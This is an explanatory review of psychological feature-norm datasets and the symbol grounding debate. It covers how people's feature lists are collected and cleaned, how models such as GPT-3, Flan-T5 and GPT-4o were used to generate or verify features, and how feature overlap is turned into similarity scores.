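# Feature norms as grounded knowledge, and whether language models can use feature overlap without grounding

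## What are feature norms, and what is grounded knowledge?

Feature norms are datasets of the properties that people list when a researcher shows them a word. Psychologists collect them to study how people store knowledge of ordinary things, and computer scientists use them to check what a program has learned about word meanings. Each entry pairs a concept, the thing or idea that the word names, with a feature, a property that someone attributed to it, such as "has wings". The entry also gives the feature's production frequency, which is the number of participants who listed it.

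Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013), in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, showed every word to 30 people and asked each of them for at least five features. For *turtle*, 23 people wrote that it has a shell, 18 that it swims, 9 that it lays eggs and 8 that it is green. Three thought of the beak. (These counts date from before the researchers cleaned the list by hand.)

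Swans and turtles both lay eggs, so the two concepts share a feature. Devereux and colleagues name wings, feathers, eggs, flying and nesting as the properties that identify a swan as a bird. A swan shares almost all five with most other birds, but only eggs with a turtle. Feature overlap measures this similarity, usually as a cosine computed from the two concepts' production frequencies.

Researchers can also score the similarity of two words from how writers use them, without asking people anything. This assumes the distributional hypothesis, which Lenci and Sahlgren state in *Distributional Semantics*: "Lexemes with similar linguistic contexts have similar meanings." (A lexeme is roughly a dictionary word.) The relevant patterns, or text statistics, include which words occur together and which appear in similar contexts. "Human" and "user" might never appear in the same document and still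 be scored as similar, because they appear in the same kinds of document.

A program can reduce these patterns to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word. The numbers place the word at a point in a space, and words at nearby points count as similar. Large language models, neural networks that learn to predict missing words from billions or trillions of words of text, also represent words this way. No single number in an embedding need stand for a feature such as "has a shell", as it would in a row of feature norms. But both embeddings and feature norms give a similarity score for any pair of words, so we can ask whether the scores agree, and what it would mean if they did.

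### The symbol grounding problem

Many people would say that agreement means little, because the participants have seen turtles and the program has only seen the word "turtle". The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the classic statement of this worry in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Suppose you had to learn Chinese with nothing but a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters you looked up would lead only to more characters. If Chinese were your second language, the task would be very hard but perhaps possible. People who decipher ancient scripts manage something like it by drawing on a first language and their experience of the world. If Chinese were your first language, Harnad thinks you could never get from the characters to what they mean.

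He was criticizing the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols according to rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. We can interpret such symbols, but then their meaning comes from us, much as the meaning of a book's words comes from its readers. What would give the symbols a meaning of their own?

Harnad sketched an answer that starts with the senses. A person first forms something like a copy of the sensory input, which is enough to judge whether two horses look alike. From many such inputs, the person then learns to detect the features that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else. The word "horse" attaches to this learned detector. Once "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded this way, a person can define "zebra" as a horse with stripes. The new word is grounded through them, so somebody who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from the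 definition.

In the zebra example, "horse" plus "stripes" is in effect a very short feature list. It helps only a person who already knows what horses and stripes look like. Feature norms have the same limitation. The file contains words and counts, and any connection these have to turtles depends on the people who wrote them or the people who read them.

"Grounding" also has more than one meaning in this literature. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) distinguishes sensorimotor grounding, which links a word's representation to sensory and motor representations in the same system, from referential grounding, which connects a representation to the world. Sensorimotor grounding doesn't guarantee referential grounding, because linking one internal representation to another doesn't explain how either comes to be about anything. Arguments over feature norms mostly concern sensorimotor grounding,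 or whether a word's representation connects to perception, action or feeling and not only to other words.

### Where meaning might come from

Theories of grounded cognition hold that knowledge stays in the systems we use to perceive and act. Barsalou (2008), in *Grounded Cognition*, describes the mechanism as simulation. When you sit in a chair, your brain captures how the chair looks and feels, the action of sitting and the sense of relaxing. When you later think about chairs, it partly reactivates those states. In the older view, which Barsalou rejects, the brain translates experience into "amodal" symbols, which belong to no particular sense, and then thinks with those.

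Barsalou, Simmons and colleagues (2003), in *Grounding conceptual knowledge in modality-specific systems*, use the feature list as an example of an amodal format. But they also report that people who simply list a concept's features produce much the same features as people told to form a mental image, and that both groups differ from people who give word associations. So a grounded theorist can consistently say that people consult a simulation to write the list and that the list itself is not a simulation.

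How much this threatens text-only models depends on whether understanding requires simulation or merely tends to come with it. In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott finds good evidence that people simulate while they read, at least for concrete scenes. After reading that someone hammered a nail into a wall, people are quicker to recognise a picture of a horizontal nail than a vertical one. But readers might first work out "horizontal nail" in some amodal form, with the visual activity following as a side effect. Trott finds the evidence that simulation is necessary spottier. In one study offering such evidence, people who tapped rhythmically with their hands got worse at remembering words for arm actions, while tapping with the feet mainly hurt memory for leg words. A model without senses could plausibly still reach humanlike comprehension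 if simulation is a side effect, but it lacks something important if simulation is necessary.

In a second family of theories, meaning consists largely in how words are used and how concepts relate to one another. Lenci (2008), in *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research*, distinguishes a weak distributional hypothesis, that text statistics merely correlate with meaning and so help us study it, from a strong one, that encountering words in context helps form their meaning in the mind. The weak hypothesis is compatible with even the strictest view of how much grounding meaning requires.

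Piantadosi and Hill (2022) go further in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, arguing that a concept gets its meaning from its role, defined by the relations between a system's internal states, and that language models likely capture important parts of this. Words like "justice" and "quark" support their case, since nobody has a sensory image of a quark. A related reply is that we can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without perceptual contact because we belong to a community with a history of using the name. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits Mandelkern and Linzen with suggesting that language models inherit reference in much the same way.

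Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accept that models draw on what people have written but reach the opposite conclusion, that models get around the symbol grounding problem without solving it. In their formal framework, a language model lacks the direct access to the world that people have through experience. It goes from a prompt to an output through text that people had already grounded, and a human reader then interprets the output. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, is surprised by what ChatGPT can do but still holds that it lacks direct sensorimotor grounding.

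Mixed theories hold that both experience and language contribute to knowledge of meaning. Lenci borrows a distinction from the philosopher Diego Marconi between inferential competence (knowing that cats are animals) and referential competence (picking out the cat in the room). He points out that you can read many pages about aardvarks and still not know how to recognise one in a zoo. Text statistics might supply much of inferential competence even if they supply no referential competence. Lenci expects the contributions of language and experience to vary, with language contributing more for abstract words and for category facts, such as that a lion is an animal. *Understanding AI* (2024) treats grounding as a matter of degree, with functional, social and causal dimensions, and argues that language models have an elementary amount of it.

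Researchers have not reached a consensus on whether a model trained on text alone could understand language. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of the natural language processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that it could, in some non-trivial sense.

### The argument from feature overlap

With these positions in view, one can state the argument that gives feature norms their importance for language models:

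1. The features people list for a concept come from their experience of the thing.
2. Feature overlap therefore measures a grounded similarity between concepts, which text statistics on their own do not.
3. If a model trained only on text matches that overlap, then either it has grounded knowledge or it reached the same structure by another route.

The premise about experience is too strong. Lenci (2018), in *Distributional Semantics and Vector Codes for Concepts and their Combinations*, counts exposure to language among the experiences that give concepts their features. His examples include a sentence about picking red cherries and a wine description with "red cherry fruit" in it, either of which could teach a reader what colour cherries are. The turtle data also include features that participants seem to have learned from language. Four participants wrote that turtles are endangered, which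 they had presumably read or heard, since you can't see it by looking at a turtle. Ten wrote that a turtle is a reptile, which also sounds more like something learned at school than from seeing turtles. Participants could have learned "is green" from either language or sight, and the norms don't record which.

This weakens the inference from feature overlap to grounded similarity but does not refute it. Feature overlap could still carry more sensory information than text statistics do. Showing this would require a direct comparison, and the finding would be about the particular features and datasets compared.

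The last step is hard to dispute, mainly because "another route" covers so much. In practice, it blocks the inference from "the model's similarities match people's" to "the model has what people have". How much the match counts as evidence also depends on one's theory of meaning. For Piantadosi and Hill, meaning comes from the relations between internal states, so a close match would be the right kind of evidence. A grounded theorist can reply that the model may share the structure of people's concepts without their grounding in experience.

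### Containing, using and grounding

Much of the confusion in this area comes from conflating three claims about a model: that it contains feature information, that it uses that information, and that its knowledge is grounded. Suppose someone loads the features for *turtle*, *swan*, and *sofa* into a spreadsheet and writes a short program that answers questions such as "Is a turtle more like a swan or a sofa?" by counting shared features. The program contains feature information, and it uses that information, because deleting the shared features changes its answer. But its knowledge isn't grounded in the sensorimotor sense, because it has no camera or body and treats "lays eggs" only as a string of characters to compare with other strings.

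One might reply that the grounding comes with the data, since the participants knew what eggs are. Their knowledge could be enough for the program's words to refer to turtles, if the argument about linguistic communities is right. But it still doesn't connect anything in the program to perception.

If the program instead ignored the spreadsheet and answered by counting how often two words appear in the same document, all the features would still be in the file, but they would no longer affect the answers. Language models can also contain information they don't use, and this is much harder to see. A researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property such as "has wings" from the model's internal representations. If the probe succeeds, that is evidence that the information is present. To find out whether the model also relies on that information when it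 judges two things alike, the researcher would have to alter it and see how the output changes.

Leading models now train on images as well as text, which some researchers see as a possible answer to the grounding problem, but adding images doesn't automatically solve the problem. Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, gave the model ImageBind pairs of sentences such as "The ranger saw the eagle in the sky" and the same sentence with the eagle in its nest. They checked whether its representation of each sentence was closer to a picture with the wings in the implied position than to one with the wings in the other position. The model was sensitive to implied shape and colour, but not to implied size, orientation or loudness.

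Image training mostly complicates the argument from feature overlap. If a model trained on photographs of turtles agrees with people that turtles are green, one can't tell whether it learned this from the text or the photographs. Text-only models are therefore the controlled case, because anything they have learned about the colour of turtles came from words, although people who could see wrote most of those words.

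## How are feature lists collected from people, cleaned and completed?

Most work on feature norms builds on a dataset that the psychologist Ken McRae and colleagues published in 2005. About 725 people supplied features for 541 living and nonliving things, such as dogs and chairs. Other groups have since reused its questionnaire or its rules for cleaning the answers, and researchers still test language models against the results. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), for example, uses the McRae counts as the human answer to whether something like a cucumber goes with "cool" or "warm".

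### From the questionnaire to a row of counts

McRae's team collected features on paper forms. According to *Conceptual Structure within and between Modalities*, each student received a form listing 20 or 24 mostly dissimilar words, with ten blank lines beside each. Thirty students answered for every concept.

*English semantic feature production norms* (Buchanan, Valentine and Maxwell, 2019) reused the instructions almost word for word. Participants read that the researchers want to know "how people read words for meaning". The instructions then suggest kinds of feature to think of, such as the thing's appearance, sound, smell, feel and taste, as well as its material, purpose and origin. A worked example lists 16 features of a duck, including that it waddles, has webbed feet, lives in ponds and is edible. Participants should work fairly quickly and try to list at least a few properties for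 each word.

The first suggestion in these instructions is to go through the five senses, so a participant who lists many sensory features is partly following the instructions. The share of sensory features in the norms is therefore a poor measure of what comes to mind unprompted.

The answers then need tidying, because people word the same thought in different ways. Devereux and colleagues automated much of McRae's procedure when they built the Cambridge (CSLB) norms. They also printed part of the half-finished list for *turtle*, so readers can follow that concept from raw answers to counts.

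A program first removes words such as "really" and "very". It also separates stems from endings, so that "is for a child" and "is for children" count as the same answer. Then it splits answers that contain more than one piece of information. "Has a long neck" becomes "has a long neck" and "has a neck", and "is green or red" becomes "is green" and "is red". In the turtle data, 23 people had written "has a shell" and two others had written that turtles have a hard shell, so splitting brings "has a shell" to 25. Three more people had mentioned eggs on the beach, so "lays eggs" rises from 9 to 12.

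Next, the researchers go through the list by hand, correcting spelling and deleting fragments that the splitting left behind, such as "does lay". They also merge phrases that mean the same thing. For example, four participants picked "is" from the form's menu of opening words and typed "endangered", while two typed the whole phrase, so the merged feature is counted as listed by six participants.

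To decide whether two phrases were synonyms, Devereux and colleagues checked whether the same participants had written both. Some participants wrote "made of cloth", others "made of fabric" and others "made of material", with no overlap between the groups. This suggests they all had one feature in mind, since a person who meant two different things would tend to list both. The researchers also compared features across concepts with latent semantic analysis, which usually computes word similarity from documents, but they ran it on the participants' counts. It picked out pairs such as "is absorbent" and "does absorb", which had similar patterns across concepts but did not necessarily appear in the same lists.

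The last step is to drop features that too few people listed. McRae's team dropped every feature listed by fewer than five of the 30 participants, which removes one person's odd idea but also some plain facts. In the answers that Devereux and colleagues printed, a cutoff of five would remove the turtle's beak, which three people listed. "Is endangered" would stay only because someone merged the two entries. "Has a tail" would stay only if the one participant who wrote "has a little tail" is counted with the four who wrote "has a tail". Devereux and colleagues kept every feature that at least two participants listed, so that users could choose their own cutoff.

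Each concept becomes a row of numbers, with one column for every feature in the dataset. *Statistical Analysis of Multisensory and Text-Derived Representations on Concept Learning* lists the 15 McRae features for *celery*, including "is green", "has stalks", "is crunchy" and "eaten with dips". "Tastes bland" and "tastes good" both appear because a row pools the answers of people who may disagree. The McRae norms contain 2,524 features, so the remaining cells in the celery row, about 2,500, are zeros.

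### How later norms differ

The CSLB norms partly replicated McRae's. Devereux and colleagues reused 490 of McRae's 541 concepts and left out those that would puzzle British participants, such as *chickadee* and *caribou*. They also added related concepts where McRae's set had only one member of a category. *Dandelion* had been the only flower, so "is a flower" looked like a feature unique to dandelions. The first release had 638 finished concepts. The 123 participants worked online at home.

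For the 415 concepts in both sets, and with the same cutoff of five, the British participants produced 14.4 features per concept, against 12.2 in the McRae norms. Fewer of these features were distinctive, meaning that they occurred in only one or two concepts (3.4 against 4.1). One would expect this, because the British set added similar concepts such as buttercup and daisy. The number of features per concept had a correlation of only 0.35 between the two sets, although Devereux and colleagues describe the sets as highly correlated. A concept with a long list in one set often had a list of average length in the other. I expect some of this difference comes from the different participants and some from the different forms, but the comparison can't separate the two.

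To cover more words, Buchanan and colleagues pooled their own earlier data with the McRae norms and another published set, then paid 198 people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to produce feature lists for 1,914 new words, at five cents a list. The combined set has 4,436 concepts, about 70% of them nouns, 15% adjectives and 12% verbs. About 2% of the new submissions were unusable, many because people had pasted text from Wikipedia.

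Buchanan and colleagues also changed what counts as a feature. In the McRae norms a feature is a short phrase, but Buchanan and colleagues count single words, so "four legs" becomes two features, "four" and "legs". They reduce each word to its root, so "leave", "leaving" and "left" all count as "leave", and they store the endings separately. Splitting phrases makes the data easier to compare with models that count words in text, but it also means that a table with four legs shares "four" with a butterfly that has four wings. The McRae norms record partial overlap differently. *Car* and *scooter* share "has wheels" but differ on "has 4 wheels" and "has 2 wheels". Such choices affect every similarity score that researchers compute from the norms.

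Buchanan and colleagues kept a feature if at least 16% of participants listed it or if it was among the top five for that word. The percentage adapts McRae's rule of five people out of 30, which is just under 17%, to groups of other sizes, such as the 60 or 70 people per word in some of the earlier data. The top-five rule presumably helps with words on which people agree less. The words they normed themselves have 6.6 features on average.

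Other groups have changed what participants respond to. In *The visual and semantic features that predict object memory*, at least 20 people looked at each of 995 object pictures, and each person had to list exactly five features. This comes closer to recording perception than a word-based study does, but participants could be describing the particular porcupine in the picture rather than porcupines in general. There are also norms for abstract words, and *The Grounding Gap* (2026) uses a set of 293 abstract nouns to compare models' own lists with people's.

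Kremer and Baroni (2010), in *A Set of Semantic Norms for German and Italian*, tried to apply McRae's coding rules to two more languages and reported where this was difficult. The McRae norms treat "carnivore" as a category and "eats meat" as a behaviour, but Kremer and Baroni thought the two phrases convey the same information and merged them. The German word for webbed feet, "Schwimmhäute", refers only to the skin, while the Italian "piedi palmati" refers to the feet, so they kept those two separate. They also had a second person sort 100 phrases per language into types such as part, function and behaviour. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.84 for German and 0.68 for Italian. That is reasonably good, but it measures only how consistently finished phrases were sorted, not how consistently they were merged.

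They could also check how much the listed features depend on language, because the participants were teenagers from the same Italian city who attended either German-language or Italian-language schools. About 60% of the concept-feature pairs produced by at least ten people in one group were also produced by at least ten in the other.

The table lists the main feature sets that people produced without help from a model. It includes *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects*, an update to a set of objects that psychologists have used for 45 years.

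| Norms | Concepts | Word types | Coding and cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| McRae and colleagues | 541 | Living and nonliving things | Short phrases; at least 5 of 30 people |
| Devereux and colleagues (CSLB) | 638 | Concrete things | Short phrases; at least 2 of 30 people |
| Buchanan and colleagues | 4,436 | Nouns, adjectives, verbs and others | Single root words; at least 16% of people, or top five |
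| Kremer and Baroni | 50 | Concrete things, in German and Italian | Phrases translated into English and coded on McRae's model |
| *The visual and semantic features that predict object memory* | 995 | Pictures of objects | Short phrases; at least three occurrences in the data |
| *Semantic properties and categorization norms* | 260 | Living and nonliving objects | Cutoff of three for the published statistics |

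### What people leave out

When people list a concept's features, they favour those that set it apart from other concepts. In *Salient semantics* (2024), the philosopher Kevin Reuter notes that all humans have kidneys, but hardly anyone asked to describe a human would mention them. Sharks rarely attack people, yet Reuter points to "attacks humans" as a prominent feature of sharks because other fish are even less likely to do it. McRae and colleagues had earlier described their participants as "somewhat biased toward information that distinguishes among concepts".

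According to Kremer and Baroni, McRae's team counted the omission of very general features as a strength, since such features do little to help people identify objects or understand language. That seems right for studying how people tell a shark from a cod, but feature overlap depends on what concepts have in common. If nobody writes that sharks, cod and humans all have kidneys, the norms will underestimate how much these concepts share.

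Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Kremer and Baroni point out that it is easy to write that a door is "used by people", but harder to describe the position and size of its handle. Most of us can recognise animals by the way they move but would struggle to describe the movement, except in easy cases such as a frog's jump.

This second gap matters for whether feature norms are a trace of sensory experience. Participants can't easily verbalise much of what they know from seeing and handling objects, and writers seldom put it into text for the same reason. The listing task therefore leaves out some of the knowledge that a text-only model is most likely to lack. A model that matches the norms well has matched the part of people's knowledge that fits into short phrases.

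A participant may also be thinking of one particular example. Buchanan and colleagues mention someone who describes their own pet dog when asked about dogs in general. Pooling answers from 30 people reduces this problem, since they won't all have the same example in mind.

People also leave out facts that they know and could easily put into words. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "has a long neck". Most people list it for giraffes and swans but for few other things. When asked directly, though, most agree that ducks, beer bottles and cellos have long necks too.

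A zero in the norms can therefore mean either "false" or "true, but nobody said so". This can mislead researchers who treat the counts as degrees of truth. *The Missing Minimal Pair* turns McRae counts into a probability by dividing the count for one feature, such as "cool", by the combined count for that feature and its alternative. Most of the human values are close to 0 or 1, because a list that includes one of the two features usually omits the other. The language models' values are much more evenly spread. At least part of the human decisiveness comes from the listing task, so this difference does not necessarily mean that the models are less decisive than people.

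### Asking people to verify features

Feature verification can fill in missing features, such as the cello's long neck, by showing people a concept and a feature and asking whether the feature is true of the concept. The problem is the number of questions, because every concept has to be paired with every feature. Researchers who have done this with people have kept to fairly small sets or to a few categories, such as animals.

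Suresh and colleagues had 786 concepts and about 8,200 features, which makes 6,436,554 concept-feature pairs. They paid people $1.40 per session of roughly 110 true-or-false judgments. At that rate, collecting five judgments on every pair would take around 290,000 sessions and cost about $400,000.

Verification also changes what the numbers mean. Production frequency shows that nearly everyone thinks of the shell when they think of a turtle and only a few think of the beak. With yes-or-no answers, both features get a 1, as do a giraffe's neck and a beer bottle's neck, so a verified table on its own has no information about prominence. Whether this improves a similarity score depends on whether people give more weight to prominent features when they judge similarity.

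### GPT-3 as the participant

In *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3*, Hansen and Hebart (2022) asked whether a model could write the lists itself. They used GPT-3, a text-trained model that OpenAI released in 2020, and 1,854 objects from the THINGS database. Each prompt contained three example questions of the form "What are the properties of a chair?", with answers copied from the McRae norms, followed by the same question about a new object. They ran every object 30 times with different examples to imitate 30 participants, then cleaned the output using rules like those for human lists.

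GPT-3 produced many more features than people do. After Hansen and Hebart removed the rare ones, 67 remained per object, compared with 13 in the McRae norms and 36 in the CSLB norms. To check the quality of the GPT-3 lists, they computed feature overlap between objects and compared it with people's similarity judgments. The correlation was 0.62 for the GPT-3 lists, 0.63 for CSLB and 0.56 for McRae.

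To test whether the CSLB and GPT-3 lists predicted people's judgments for the same reasons, Hansen and Hebart divided the variance in those judgments according to which lists could account for it. Both sets could account for the same 34.8%, while another 5.0% was unique to the CSLB lists and 3.8% to the GPT-3 lists. The part unique to CSLB would probably be larger if human lists contained a lot of information relevant to similarity that a text-trained model lacked. The lists still differed in some details, with farm animals forming a clearer group in the GPT-3 lists and dangerous animals in the CSLB lists.

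How much this result can be trusted depends on how much the examples in the prompt contributed. Hansen and Hebart warn that GPT-3 may have imitated the human lists in its prompt instead of drawing on what it had learned in training. Their data offer slight evidence of this, because although GPT-3 gave more features about an object's function than the CSLB participants did, its mix of feature types was closer to that of the McRae norms, the source of the examples. But three examples can't explain how GPT-3 produced suitable features for hundreds of other objects. The examples may have influenced which kinds of feature it gave, while the facts about each object had to come from its training.

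### NOVA: people list, models verify

To build the dataset NOVA (Norms Optimized Via AI), Suresh and colleagues took features supplied by people and used models to determine which concepts each feature applies to.

Fifty people on Mechanical Turk each saw up to 75 of the 786 words and typed as many features as they could. This produced about 25,000 different features. The researchers used GPT-3 embeddings to merge near-identical phrasings, such as "is furry" and "feels furry", while keeping "is hairy" separate. They then randomly sampled about 8,200 features to keep the remaining work manageable.

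For verification, the researchers first had Flan-T5 XXL, an open model from Google, mark every pair that people hadn't already supplied as true or false. Flan-T5 was cheap to run but marked too many pairs true, so the researchers put the same question to OpenAI's GPT-4o for every pair it marked true, and filled in the cell only if both models agreed. They didn't recheck the pairs Flan-T5 marked false, so any mistakes there went uncaught.

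The average number of features per concept rose from about 20 to about 700. In the human lists, 78% of features belonged to only one concept and so couldn't contribute to overlap. After verification, that share fell to 5%.

But are the added features true? To find out, Suresh and colleagues collected at least five human judgments on each of 10,545 pairs. People disagreed with each other on about 40% of them. On the 6,122 pairs where everyone had given the same answer, the researchers compared the models with the people, using a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). It combines the hit rate, which is how often the models say "true" when people do, with the false-alarm rate, which is how often they say "true" when people say "false":

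d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the models output "true" equally often for true and false pairs. NOVA's method scored above 3, which is very good. A d′ of 3 could come from 93% hits and 7% false alarms, or from 75% hits and 1% false alarms.

With millions of pairs, however, the difference between 7% and 1% matters a great deal, and even 1% isn't negligible. Most pairs are false, such as "an alligator has wheels". If 1% of the roughly 5.9 million false pairs were marked true, each concept would have an average of about 75 wrong features, more than three times the number people had listed for it. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may account for some of the increase.

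Flan-T5 answered "true" for 534,010 pairs, or about 680 per concept. Adding the 20 features per concept that people had listed gives 700, the final average. Unless one of the reported figures is wrong, GPT-4o must have overturned very few of Flan-T5's answers in the second check. This is odd, because GPT-4o was included because Flan-T5 answers "true" too often.

The d′ also excludes the pairs that people disagreed on. This was reasonable, because either answer would have agreed with somebody. But the finished table still has a 1 or a 0 in those cells, and they make up about 40% of the table if the sample is representative.

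The second test compared similarity judgments with people's own choices. On each trial, 31 students saw a target word and picked which of two other words was more similar to it. The researchers chose 1,424 triplets on which NOVA and the human-only table disagreed. For *accordion*, for example, NOVA put *flute* closer than *geyser*, while the human-only table put *geyser* closer. The students' majority choice matched NOVA on 86.2% of the triplets and the human-only table on the other 13.8%. FastText, a set of word embeddings trained on text, matched the majority choice on 60.4%.

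I find this convincing evidence that verification repairs sparse lists, but weaker evidence against human norms in general. Fifty people with at most 75 words each produced at most 3,750 lists, or fewer than five per concept, while McRae's team had 30 per concept. The researchers then discarded more than half of the merged features at random. A table that places an accordion closer to a geyser than to a flute is a weak baseline, and a comparison with the McRae or CSLB norms would have been more informative. The researchers also picked the triplets because the two tables disagreed on them, so the percentages would probably be different for randomly chosen words.

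The gap between 86% and 60% shows that true-or-false answers from large language models, arranged under features that people thought of, predict similarity judgments better than an older kind of embedding does. It doesn't show that features capture information missing from text, because nearly all the entries in NOVA came from Flan-T5 and GPT-4o, which learned most of what they know from text.

### Testing models against norms that models helped to write

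Psychologists can use NOVA to predict which words people find similar without worrying much about where its entries came from, because the students' choices were an independent check. The origin matters a lot when testing whether language models match people's feature knowledge, because people supplied only about 3% of NOVA's positive entries. Close agreement between GPT-4o's similarities and NOVA's could simply reflect the entries that GPT-4o itself and Flan-T5 supplied. Mistakes shared by those two models would be scored as correct, so a model that avoided them would score lower.

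Norms collected only from people avoid this, but the model may have been trained on them. The McRae norms have been free to download since 2005. In *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) call it data contamination when the same data are used to train and evaluate a model. A contaminated model might reproduce the published features of a turtle but do much worse on an animal that isn't in the norms.

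*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) provides direct evidence of this kind of recall for other psychological material. It tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires and found that they could recall the questions accurately, identify how answers are scored, and adjust their answers to reach a chosen score. Feature norms are large tables rather than short questionnaires, so models may remember them less well, but they may still remember some of the best-known set.

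This problem could affect Hansen and Hebart's comparison. To compare the three sets fairly, they used only the 317 objects that appear in the McRae norms, the CSLB norms and their own, so every object in the test had published features. Human similarity judgments were available for all 1,854 objects. Comparing the GPT-3 lists with those judgments for the objects in neither the McRae nor the CSLB norms would have shown whether the lists were equally good there.

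Conde and colleagues suggest several ways to deal with contamination. With a fully open model, researchers can search the training data for the norms. With a commercial model, they can use data published after the training cutoff, if they trust the company's stated date, or apply statistical tests for memorised text, though these tests can miss cases. The best option is to collect new data. For feature norms, this would mean using new concepts as well as new participants, because a second group of people will mostly list the same features for the same concepts, such as that turtles have shells.

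They also recommend using models to add to human norms, not to replace them, and checking the method against human data before publishing any model-made norms. Success with one kind of norm doesn't guarantee success with another. *To Words and Beyond* (2026) found that models' estimates of how memorable a word or sentence is had no correlation with human results when the models hadn't been trained on human examples, although training on a few hundred generally brought the estimates close to the human results. So NOVA's good score on true-or-false questions about objects is no reason to trust the same models to judge, for example, how prominent each feature is.

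Even newly collected data may include answers that participants copied from websites or chatbots. Buchanan and colleagues could spot answers from Wikipedia because the copied text kept the page formatting. Chatbot answers are harder to recognise, particularly in a task that asks for short, ordinary phrases. Conde and colleagues, who mainly discuss ratings, advise checking whether a participant's answers correlate more strongly with a popular model's answers than with other participants'. The check works less well as models get better at answering like the average person, because an honest participant with typical views will then resemble the model too.

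## How do feature lists become a measure of word similarity?

Once researchers have cleaned a set of norms, each concept is a row of counts, and comparing two concepts means comparing their rows. Here is an invented example, with 30 participants for each concept:

| Concept | yellow | fruit | sour | bird | sings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 24 | 20 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Banana | 25 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
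| Canary | 18 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 15 |

The usual measure of feature overlap is the cosine:

cosine(A, B) = Σ AᵢBᵢ ÷ (√Σ Aᵢ² × √Σ Bᵢ²)

Aᵢ is the number of people who listed feature *i* for concept A, Bᵢ is the same count for concept B, and Σ means the sum over every feature in the dataset.

The numerator measures what the two lists share. You multiply the two counts for each feature and add the products, so a feature that people listed for only one concept adds nothing. Lemon and banana share "yellow" and "fruit", which gives 24 × 25 + 20 × 21 = 1,020. Lemon and canary share only "yellow", which gives 24 × 18 = 432.

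The denominator includes every feature people listed for either concept, whether or not the two share it. The length of a concept's row is the square root of the sum of its squared counts, which is 38.2 for lemon, 32.6 for banana and 35 for canary. Without dividing by these lengths, a concept people wrote a lot about would look similar to almost everything. "Sour" has an effect only in the denominator, where it makes lemon's row longer and so lowers lemon's similarity to anything that isn't sour.

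The cosine is therefore about .82 for lemon and banana and .32 for lemon and canary. A score of 0 means two concepts share no features, and 1 means people listed the same features in the same proportions for both. Because only the proportions matter, Buchanan and colleagues can use percentages of participants instead of raw counts, and the number of participants can differ from word to word.

Multiplying the counts gives the most weight to features that many people listed. If three people had listed "has seeds" for lemon and three for banana, the numerator would rise by only 9, from 1,020 to 1,029. The beak that three people listed for turtle would hardly affect its similarity to a bird, even if it met the cutoff.

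Cosines between real feature lists are often lower than one might expect. Before the 2005 norms, McRae, de Sa and Seidenberg (1997) collected lists for 190 concepts from 300 students for *On the Nature and Scope of Featural Representations of Word Meaning*. Sofa and couch had a cosine of .88, pineapple and coconut .42, screwdriver and drill .21, and chair and whale 0. No student described both a sofa and a couch, so that pair's cosine is probably below 1 partly because different people thought of different features to list.

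### How much of the overlap is category membership?

In the invented example, "fruit" accounts for 420 of the 1,020 points in the numerator for lemon and banana. Many researchers don't count such category labels as proper features. Devereux and colleagues left them out of their analyses of the CSLB norms but kept them, tagged, in the published files so that others could decide whether to include them.

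If we delete "fruit" and "bird", the cosine for lemon and banana falls from .82 to .74, and the cosine for lemon and canary rises from .32 to .57, even though the values for the remaining features haven't changed. "Fruit" made the lemon's row longer and "bird" did the same for the canary's, so without them "yellow" is a larger part of both. The banana is now slightly closer to the canary (.77) than to the lemon (.74).

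Rows this short exaggerate the effect, since real lists would also include features such as peel and feathers. But much of the overlap between two concepts can come from shared category membership. A program with no information about colour or taste would still rank these pairs correctly if it were given the facts that lemons and bananas are fruit and canaries are birds.

Deleting the labels doesn't remove all of this, because other features also tend to go with a category. Anything with feathers probably also has wings and lays eggs. When Devereux and colleagues grouped 49 land animals by their cosines, with labels excluded, the amphibians and reptiles still separated from the rest. So if a text-only model's similarities closely match feature overlap across fruit, birds and furniture, that is fairly weak evidence that the model has detailed knowledge of features. Comparing the model with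 the norms on which fruit are most alike would be more informative.

### Other ways to compare two lists

The simplest way to measure similarity is to count the features two words share. Lemon and banana, for example, share two, while lemon and canary share one. This method gives every feature equal weight, doesn't count differences, and tends to give higher scores to concepts with long feature lists.

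A cosine computed from yes-or-no entries, such as those in a verified table, corrects for the length of the lists but still gives every feature equal weight. It divides the number of shared features by the square root of the product of the two list lengths. For lemon and banana this is 2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or .82, the same as before to two decimal places. Production frequency makes little difference here because the invented counts are all fairly high. It would matter more if the feature listed most often for one concept were rarely listed for the other.

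Amos Tversky, a psychologist, gave the best-known general account. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, proposed the contrast model, in which similarity rises with the features that two things share and falls with those that only one of them has:

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

A ∩ B is the set of features that *a* and *b* share, A − B is the set that only *a* has, and B − A is the set that only *b* has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and the weights θ, α and β can change with the task. If α and β are zero and every feature is equally prominent, the model reduces to counting shared features. If θ is zero, similarity depends only on the features that *a* and *b* don't share.

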